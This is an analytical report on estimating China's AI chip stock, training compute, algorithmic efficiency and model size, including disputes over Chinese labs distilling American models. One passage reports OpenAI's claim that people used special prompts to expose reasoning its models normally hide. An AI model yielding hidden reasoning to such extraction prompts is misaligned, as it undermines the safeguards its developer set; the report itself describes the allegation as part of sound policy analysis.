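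The lowest estimate came from the American government. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, though he warned against complacency because China was catching up fast. UDN's *美商務部談出口管制 限縮華為AI晶片產量* (2025) reports the figure but doesn't explain how it was derived. The figure would be easier to defend if it excluded chips Huawei assembled from stockpiled foreign parts.

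Those stockpiles were large. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (SemiAnalysis, September 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in breach of export controls. They also estimated that China had bought 13 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Seven million of those stacks came from Samsung in the month between the announcement of an American ban and its enforcement. They put 2025 production at 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs, and called the 200,000 figure far too low.

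Patel and colleagues expected the memory to run out around the end of 2025 and chip output to fall as a result. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make plenty of dies by then, but they thought the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

Epoch AI (2026), in a study of Huawei's chips, reached almost the same figure for 2025, 800,000, but estimated that output would rise to 1.5 million in 2026. One part of its calculation shows how sensitive the result is. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks and assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which gives 10.4 million. It subtracts the memory in about 300,000 older 910Bs, at four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, at eight, allowing for a packaging yield of 80%:

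$$10.4 - \frac{0.3 \times 4 + 0.61 \times 8}{0.8} = 2.8\ \text{million stacks}$$

At the same yield, the remainder is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000.

Including memory smuggled in 2025 raises the estimate from 280,000 chips to 430,000. Epoch AI estimates the amount smuggled from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative. It then adds 320,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT chips, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. The remaining 750,000 chips, half the total, are a cheaper model, the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory that China can make in large quantities.

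The 950PR accounts for most of the gap between Epoch AI's 1.5 million and SemiAnalysis' 250,000 to 300,000. For Chinese HBM alone, the two estimates are nearly the same. SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei avoided this problem by designing the 950PR for the first stage of answering a query, when the model processes the prompt and memory speed matters less.

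*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, falls in between, with a middle case of 400,000 chips for 2025 and an aggressive case of 800,000. McGuire describes the aggressive case as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published a central estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. He credits SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which looks like its 2026 forecast attached to the wrong year. His conclusion still holds, since even in his aggressive case Huawei's computing output would be only about 5% of Nvidia's.

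| Estimate | Date | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 | What drives the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | None given | Not explained |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | Foreign memory runs out |
| McGuire, middle case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | Top of the range he found, then growth |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | Double the middle case |
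| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Old stock, smuggling and slower memory |

Huawei has published dates and specifications for its chips, but only second-hand reports give quantities. McGuire cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips in 2025, and Epoch AI cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 figure matches Epoch AI's estimate, but Huawei's expectation is weak evidence of how many chips its factories will deliver.

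Later evidence counts against the 200,000 figure. A teardown of the 910C, described by Epoch AI, found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so Huawei was using the stockpiles, though the teardown can't show how many chips it made. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree on 2025, but this is less reassuring because both start from the same memory stockpile. Epoch AI has also revised its own view. Its earlier *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* repeated reports of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, a year for which SemiAnalysis now counts 507,000 Ascends.

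### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling leaves evidence both when chips disappear from legal supply and when they are sold in China. Epoch AI used each type of evidence to make a separate estimate of the total smuggled.

It began with alleged diversions in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases dominate. The alleged scheme by employees of the server maker Supermicro accounts for about 141,000, and chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for 111,000. The estimate then has roughly this form:

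$$S = \frac{r \times \sum_i a_i q_i}{d}$$

where $q_i$ is the quantity alleged in case $i$, $a_i$ the share of it that reached China, $r$ the reliability of such reports (about 80%) and $d$ the share of all smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's middle value for $d$ is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%.

The detection rate matters most. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discounts. The total is about 190,000 if 80% of smuggling is detected, but 1.5 million if only 10% is. Epoch AI's estimate from the diversion evidence is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate could explain nearly all of the spread. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on those for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are not much like smuggling servers.

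The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the chips each sells in a year. Reporters found dozens of dealers, and each dealer's annual sales could plausibly be anywhere from 204 to 12,000 chips. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's published figure of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, is a weighted blend of both methods. The blended range is narrower than either method's own range. It should probably be wider, because the two methods share several cases and news reports, so their errors are not independent.

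Other published estimates provide only a limited check, because they build on one another. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on it. Epoch AI counts 23% more chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more computing capacity, because it thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell generation.

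New evidence has moved these numbers in both directions. After the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. In December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, told Congress that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any chips to China, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. He has obvious reasons to say so, but the claim matters because Megaspeed makes up almost 40% of Epoch AI's documented total. Epoch AI's model already allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

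The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models which suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips. If the finding holds up, Chinese developers had access to these chips, but the patterns would presumably be the same whether they smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

### Rented capacity

Rented compute is the largest term in ChinaTalk's sum and probably the least certain. To estimate it, ChinaTalk starts from known projects, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, assigns each a range of sizes, and applies a multiplier for projects nobody has found. The four big American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

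An analyst can also calculate an upper bound. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts chips that went to China, to companies without a cloud business, and to the leading American laboratories. About 9 million remain for rent. ChinaTalk's estimate would be 11% of that, which is possible, but the upper bound is too high to be much of a test.

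ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because communicating over long distances causes delays. The objection seems weak, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the customer's distance from it matters little. A rule of 16 November 2026 may reduce the term in future. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026) reports that the rule limits sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips.

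### The sum for 2026

Adding the year's evidence to ChinaTalk's starting stock gives a rough total for the chips inside China, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Term | Held at end of 2025 | Added in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.1 | Nvidia's sales, without the Hong Kong stock |
| Domestic production | 0.90 | 1.1 | Epoch AI's 0.88 for Huawei, plus other makers at their earlier share |
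| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.05–0.5 | The Substrate's forecast, or a repeat of Epoch AI's 2025 figure |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.3–1.7 | |

China would then end the year with 3.1 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or somewhat over 4 million counting rented capacity at its 2025 level. This range is too narrow because it varies only the smuggling estimate, and some chips made late in the year will still be in warehouses. On these figures, Huawei's campus at Horinger would hold less than 3% of the chips in the country.

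The low smuggling figure comes from The Substrate's forecast of 20,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 2,000 to 100,000. Even the top of that interval, about 250,000 H100-equivalents, is roughly half of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025. Few legal H200s seem to have arrived, so a switch from smuggled to legal chips probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

A comparison with Nvidia is much more reliable. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, over thirteen times the higher figure for China's additions, and no plausible error in the smuggling estimate would close that gap.

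A close match between two totals can be misleading. A second ChinaTalk article estimated China's compute from the demand side, by adding up the work its AI companies need to do, and also got 2.8 million. But the article describes this method as less precise than counting chips, and the chip count could itself be off by more than a million either way. Two estimates this uncertain would usually differ by more, even if both methods were sound, so the close match is partly luck. Bookkeeping errors can also be large. According to its changelog, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had overstated the world's stock by about a million H100-equivalents, more than its total estimate of smuggling into China, because it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from a category called "Other".

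### When the units disagree

Assessors sometimes disagree about quantity because they count different things. According to UDN, a representative said at a congressional hearing that Huawei had obtained about 3 million AI chips from TSMC. SemiAnalysis gives nearly the same number, but it counts dies. Each 910C needs two dies, so 3 million dies make at most 1.5 million 910Cs.

Counts of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut dies, pose a similar problem. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) gives SMIC's capacity as about 1.12 million wafers a month, while SemiAnalysis forecast 60,000 for 2026. The larger figure covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, in eight-inch equivalents, while the smaller covers only its advanced processes, which normally use twelve-inch wafers with 2.25 times the area. Converted to eight-inch equivalents,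 the advanced capacity is about 12% of the total.

H100-equivalents count only arithmetic, which can understate how useful the H20 is for running trained models. The H20 does about 15% of an H100's arithmetic, so China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. But running a trained model often depends more on how fast memory delivers data, and the H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.35. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the arithmetic-based count. An analyst would rank the H20 far below the H100 for training but might rank it above the H100 for serving customers.

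The same problem explains why The Substrate gives two totals for 2026, 320,000 B300-equivalents for training and 670,000 for inference (running trained models). Both totals cover the same chips, so adding them would count every chip twice.

Even the ranking of Huawei's own chips depends on how they are measured. McGuire says the Ascend 950 will be less powerful than the older 910C, while Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip. Epoch AI rates the 910C at nearly 0.8 of an H100, using its 16-bit arithmetic because the chip does not natively support the 8-bit format. The 950, which does support that format, is worth about half an H100, but it is faster than the 910C on 8-bit work.

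The comparison with Nvidia also depends on this kind of choice. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's output for 2026 at about 25 times Huawei's if it counts every Ascend chip, and nearly 200 times if it counts only those with Chinese-made HBM. For the chips with Chinese-made HBM, comparing memory bandwidth lowers the ratio to 71.

Chinese official totals are the hardest to convert. A reader's comment below ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops, or $1.59 \times 10^{21}$ operations a second, at the end of 2025. The comment does not give the precision, and chips work much faster with shorter numbers. Chinese totals often use 32-bit numbers (FP32), on which an H100 manages about 67 trillion operations a second in ordinary arithmetic. At that precision, the official total would equal 24 million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's figure for the whole world.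 It would equal 1.6 million with 16-bit numbers and 0.8 million with 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit reading is probably right because only it comes close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but an analyst who chooses it for that reason can no longer use the official figure as an independent check.

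## From training compute to capability

A country's stock of chips limits how many models its companies can train and how many customers they can serve. It is a poor guide to how good their best models will be, because a single training run may need only a small fraction of the stock. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips, less than 0.1% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies could use a year later. To judge a model from compute, an assessor therefore has to estimate the size of its training run and then estimate how capable a model a run of that size can produce. The first estimate can be surprisingly accurate, but the second is much less so.

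### Two ways to count a training run

The hardware method multiplies the chips by their peak speed, their utilisation (the fraction of that peak which the run achieved) and the seconds they worked:

$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ counts only the chips that worked on the run. The other method counts the arithmetic that the model itself requires:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all.

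Epoch AI described both methods in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. In *Estimation*, the guide to its current database, it prefers the second when the details are available. The hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation, which is typically 30–50% for large runs. When Epoch AI studied the growth of training compute, it had utilisation figures for only 22 models.

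DeepSeek published enough about V3 to try both. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means that each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and it read 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The operation count is then

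$$6 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Pre-training took 2.664 million hours of chip time, or $9.6 \times 10^9$ chip-seconds. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same computing power but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* assumes a peak of $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second. The hardware method gives

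$$(9.6 \times 10^9) \times (1.5 \times 10^{15}) \times u \approx 1.4 \times 10^{25} \times u$$

A utilisation of 30–50% gives 4.3 to $7.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is 1.3 to 2.2 times the operation count. The two methods agree exactly if the utilisation was 23%, the figure Epoch AI reports. But Epoch AI gets that figure by dividing one result by the other, so it can't serve as a check. An analyst who had wrongly assumed 16-bit arithmetic would have used a peak of about $10^{15}$ and arrived at 2.9 to $4.8 \times 10^{24}$, a range that happens to include the operation count.

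*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a more independent test. It estimates the token count with the "Chinchilla rule" of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, which suggests 13.4 trillion tokens for a model of V3's size. Its formulas then give $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for all of training. An outsider could have come within about 12% of the operation count without knowing how much text V3 was trained on. They would still have needed to know the number of active parameters, because using all 671 billion in the formula gives $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

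These checks show that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. Anyone can confirm the parameter counts, because V3's weights are open, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens and chip-hours it used. To hide a larger run, a company would have to understate both in proportion, which would be easy.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated V3's famous $5.576 million cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, so the figure adds no evidence about the run beyond the chip-hours. At about $1.16 an hour, the price implied by *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, the same run would have cost $3.2 million.

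The technical report excludes earlier research and trial runs from the total, and these can easily cost more than the final run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reporting that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to training runs or serving customers. The rental price also doesn't show what it costs to have the chips available. Buying 2,048 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost about $61 million, and DeepSeek seems to have had many more. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the investment fund High-Flyer, shared access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which they also used for trading, research and customer service.

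Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warns against using the $5 million figure for DeepSeek V3 to estimate what frontier models cost. The figure is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final training run with a finished recipe and rented chips. A government estimating how many companies could develop such a model from scratch would also need to include the cost of finding the recipe.

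The gap between 2,048 chips and 50,000 also shows how wrong a hardware-based estimate can be. An analyst who had a perfect count of the fleet, but assumed that half of it was used to train V3 for the known 54 days, would get an estimate 12 times too high.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

Analysts use compute as a guide to capability because, within one family of models, performance improves quite regularly with the size of the run. A scaling law describes this relationship. It usually predicts the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

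$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-\gamma}$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and $k$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the curve to real models. If $\gamma$ is 0.15, roughly what published fits suggest, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining removable part of the loss by 29%.

Loss is still some way from capability. A slightly lower loss might make a model much better at programming or hardly change it. To connect compute with test results, Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve to their scores on each benchmark:

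$$s(C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\log_{10} C - m)}}$$

where $m$ is the point on the compute scale at which the score reaches 50% and $a$ sets how steeply it rises. It also reads these curves backward to estimate the compute of models whose developers have not disclosed it. The reverse reading works best in the middle of the curve. With $a = 2$, an illustrative value, the difference between scores of 48% and 52% corresponds to a factor of 1.2 in compute, whereas the difference between 94% and 98% corresponds to a factor of 3.7. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks and checks the fit by leaving some results out.

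Epoch AI inferred some of the compute figures in its database from models' benchmark scores. Using these figures to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular, because the estimates already depend on that relationship. Epoch AI labels them and advises researchers to exclude them from such studies.

The cleanest published fit uses models from a single developer. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Methods presumably changed little in that time, so most of the differences in score should come from compute. The trend predicted how much OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4 with ten times the pre-training compute, and GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. But a fit to one family doesn't measure how far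 different developers' models scatter around a common line, and that scatter determines how wrong an outsider's estimate of an unfamiliar model will be.

One pair of models gives a rough idea of it. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek V3, according to Epoch AI, and performed much worse. V3 had several architectural improvements that the older model lacked. Analysts try to account for such differences with effective compute:

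$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times A$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, the amount of older-style training that one unit of compute can now replace. Merely to match Llama 3 70B on half the compute, V3 needed an $A$ twice as high. Since it did better, its advantage must have been larger.

How fast $A$ grows is very uncertain. Published estimates range from about 3 times a year to between 16 and 60 times a year, partly because they measure different things. The low estimates tend to come from fitting long-run trends in how well models predict text. The highest come from measuring how much less compute later models need to match an earlier model's benchmark scores, so they also include the effects of better data and of learning from other models' answers.

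| Growth in efficiency per year | Gain over eight months | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 9 times |
| 16 times | 6.3 times | 256 times |
| 60 times | 15 times | 3,600 times |

NIST's testers reported an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the lowest rate of progress, a developer that far behind would need about half of the leader's original compute to catch up, and at the highest rate, about a fifteenth. A chip shortage looks like a serious obstacle in the first case and a minor one in the second.

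Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, says that structural changes in Kimi K3 made training scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as in K2, the previous version (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). This figure is close to the lowest of the annual rates above, but it is the company's claim about its own product.

The same article gives enough detail for a rough estimate of K3's compute. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. If nearly all the parameters are in the experts, about 50 billion are active at once. Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, described getting the results of 40 trillion training tokens from 20 trillion. If K3 was trained on 20 trillion, pre-training took about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, only twice as much as V3. The true figure could well be several times higher, since the token count is a guess and the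 calculation omits later training. Even so, in July 2026 K3 ranked third in the world on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

### When less compute makes a better model

GPT-5 is the best-known exception to the rule that better models take more training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it very likely took less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. (Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text.) Each earlier generation of GPT had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that if GPT-5 had followed this pattern, it would have needed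 $10^{27}$ FLOP for pre-training alone.

GPT-4.5 apparently disappointed OpenAI. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This is consistent with tmychow's finding that GPT-4.5 was on trend. More pre-training had produced the usual improvement, but other developers had found more efficient ways to get larger gains.

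Reinforcement learning is the main way to add capability after pre-training. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. DeepSeek used this method to turn V3's base model into R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the added cost at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. At $2 an hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, which adds about 5% to the total for V3. An analyst who estimated only pre-training compute would have given the two models the same estimate and missed the reasoning ability that made R1 famous.

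Reasoning also moves some of the compute from training to use. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or $7.4 \times 10^{10}$ for a model like V3. A direct answer of 500 tokens needs $3.7 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP, while 20,000 tokens of reasoning need 40 times as much, with no change in training compute. The model's capability therefore depends partly on how much compute its user allows for each question, so an estimate of that capability has to state the amount.

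### Distillation

All of these methods improve how a developer uses its own compute, but distillation lets a developer benefit from someone else's by training on a stronger model's outputs. Those outputs can include that model's reasoning steps, and the developer doesn't have to repeat the training that made the reasoning possible.

In one undisputed example, DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability into V3 from one of its R1 models. V3's technical report says this "notably improves its reasoning performance". All of V3's post-training, including this transfer, took 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of the total. Nobody could have detected a change that small by estimating the run's compute from chips or power.

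The disputed cases involve American models. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and allege that the companies got around regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries and shared premium accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory's most recent example is Z.AI, which had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

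The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They are probably right about the omission, but the data may have cost little to buy. Ten billion tokens at an assumed $15 per million would cost $150,000, about 3% of the published figure. Training V3 on those tokens would take $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, less than 0.1% of the original run. The larger omission is what American companies spent to create the models that produced the data, which would not appear in DeepSeek's accounts even if they were accurate.

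The advisory lists GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But GPT-5 came out in the summer of 2025, well after the releases of V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1 that kept the same names. If so, the list is weak evidence about the models that first alarmed Washington.

DeepSeek had denied a narrower charge a year earlier, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in September 2025. The company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. It acknowledged that the base model was trained on web pages, which would have included some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that the denial was true, but he thought other laboratories'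 replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked without OpenAI's examples. The advisory also lists other American developers and skills such as legal work and creative writing, which the denial does not cover.

Moonshot's denial also came before the advisory. 李 reports that on 21 July 2026 Huang attributed K3's gains to original changes to its architecture and denied that it was a distilled copy of an existing model. The same article says that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had attacked K3's release but accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports researchers' objection that there was no evidence for the American claims. The advisory later alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

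The companies have published little in direct reply to the advisory. None of the six immediately answered Bloomberg's questions (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*), and Moonshot declined to comment to AFP (*China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, The Straits Times). A Commerce Ministry spokesperson responded for China's government, calling the accusations groundless, describing distillation as common practice worldwide and saying that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*).

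On 30 September, OpenAI also alleged that Moonshot had distilled its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said that people had used special prompts to expose reasoning that its models normally hide. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* dates the start of this activity to 1 July and its peak, of up to 16,000 requests, to 24 and 25 July. OpenAI believes a core group of those involved had links to Moonshot, though it is not sure that everyone belonged to the same group. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so answers collected on the busiest days can't have contributed to that version and would have been more useful for a later model.

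An assessor can work out how distillation would affect an estimate without settling these disputes. Distillation raises $A$, but the gain depends on access to a stronger model. If American companies block it, or follow the agencies' advice and secretly degrade their answers to suspicious accounts, the followers' efficiency could fall even if their chips and methods stayed the same. Distillation is also much more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the allegations were still contested, but that Washington, after so much work on controlling chips, may also have to treat models' outputs "as a form of technology transfer".

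### How the errors combine

Suppose an analyst has only a satellite picture of a data centre and wants to know the effective compute of a model trained there. The power estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, as the cooling method suggests. The other factors are assumptions: 1.5 for the mix of chips, 2 for the share of them that worked on the run, and 3 for the developer's algorithmic efficiency. If the errors are independent and each factor covers the truth equally often, the logarithms combine as

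$$F = \exp\sqrt{(\ln 1.4)^2 + (\ln 1.5)^2 + (\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 3)^2} \approx 4.1$$

| Source of error | Assumed factor | Squared logarithm | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.4 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Chip mix | 1.5 | 0.16 | 8% |
| Share used for the run | 2 | 0.48 | 24% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 1.21 | 61% |

The true value could thus be about four times the estimate or a quarter of it. Knowing the power and the chips exactly would reduce the factor only from 4.1 to 3.7, while knowing the efficiency exactly would reduce it to 2.4. The calculation leaves out utilisation, but including a typical error for it, a factor of about 1.3, would raise the total only to 4.2.

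A factor of four makes a substantial difference to a test score. On the illustrative benchmark curve above, if the central estimate predicts a score of 50%, the range runs from 23% to 77%.

The assumptions are also fairly optimistic. If the analyst could be wrong about the share of chips by a factor of 12, as in the DeepSeek example, the combined factor rises to 16. The errors may not be independent, since an analyst who underestimates a secretive company's chips may underestimate its methods for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, the original four factors combine to about 8. If all four errors are at their limits in the same direction, the factors multiply to 12.6.

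Compute estimates for closed models can be even less certain. Epoch AI gives each of its estimates one of three confidence ratings, which are meant to put the true value within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate nine times in ten. Its estimate for GPT-4 has the widest range because it relies on second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training time. Inferring capability from compute adds further uncertainty.

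### Conclusions that compute can still support

With errors this large, compute estimates can rank two models only when the estimates are far apart. If each estimate carries an independent error of a factor of 4.1, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 7, so an analyst should hesitate to say which model had more effective compute unless the estimates differ by more than that. For two models from the same developer and period, the error in efficiency largely cancels, and the threshold falls to about 3.4.

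Some gaps in training compute are much wider. Estimates in *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, put Kimi K2 and a 2025 update of R1 at about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. Adjusting for the Chinese models' designs narrows the gap only to 70 to 140 times. GPT-4.5 almost certainly used more effective compute in pre-training than either, but R1 is a reason not to infer that it was better at mathematics.

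Compute is more reliable for ruling out particular training runs. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, a cluster of 2,048 H800s would take 15 to 30 years to complete a run the size of GPT-4.5's, so a developer with only that cluster could not have done it. With 50,000 such chips, the same run would take 7 to 15 months, which is expensive but possible. This reasoning rules out only the run itself, since a developer without enough compute for it might still get some of the resulting capability by distillation.

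Trends over several years are also fairly reliable, because constant errors don't affect the growth rate. These trends are better for describing the industry than for predicting any one company's next model. Epoch AI treated GPT-5 as an exception to the trend and expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. An analyst who relied on the trend in early 2025 would have correctly predicted the general direction of spending on compute but been wrong about OpenAI's next flagship.

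## From a model's answers, speed and price to its size and origin

Analysts need the number of active parameters to calculate how many operations a training run used, but the makers of closed models rarely publish it. Any customer can still observe such a model's speed, price and answers. Analysts have used all three to estimate a model's size, and the answers to work out which other models it descends from. Size estimates for one model can differ by a factor of six or more. Some of the methods measure mainly the active parameters and others the total.

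### Speed and price

Inference economics studies how fast and how cheaply a trained model can run. To write one token, the chips have to read the active parameters out of memory, so the speed of the memory sets a limit. For a single customer it is

$$s \le \frac{n \times B}{P \times b}$$

where $s$ is the number of tokens a second, $n$ the number of chips, $B$ the memory bandwidth of each, $P$ the number of active parameters and $b$ the bytes that store each one. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second on eight H100s, which each read 3.35 terabytes a second, and takes one byte per parameter. It can have at most 268 billion active parameters.

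More chips raise this limit, but they have to exchange results many times per token. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* divides the time per token into arithmetic, memory reads, data transfer and fixed delays, and finds that the fixed delays matter a great deal when a model runs fast. Combining results across an H100 server takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. A model that did this 200 times per token would spend at least 6 milliseconds on it, so it could not exceed 167 tokens a second.

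For dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, Epoch AI finds that speed falls roughly with the square root of the parameter count and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth. An analyst who wants the size has to turn this around:

$$P \propto \frac{B^{2/3}}{s^2}$$

Because the size estimate depends on the square of the speed, mistakes about speed lead to larger mistakes about size. In speculative decoding, a fast method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which can double the speed without changing the answers. An analyst who did not know about that doubling would underestimate the model's size by a factor of four. Assuming H100s when the host uses B200s, which have about 2.4 times the bandwidth, leads to an underestimate by a factor of 1.8. With mixture-of-experts models, when a server handles many customers together, their tokens go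 to different experts, so the chips may have to read most of the model at each step, and the speed then depends partly on total parameters.

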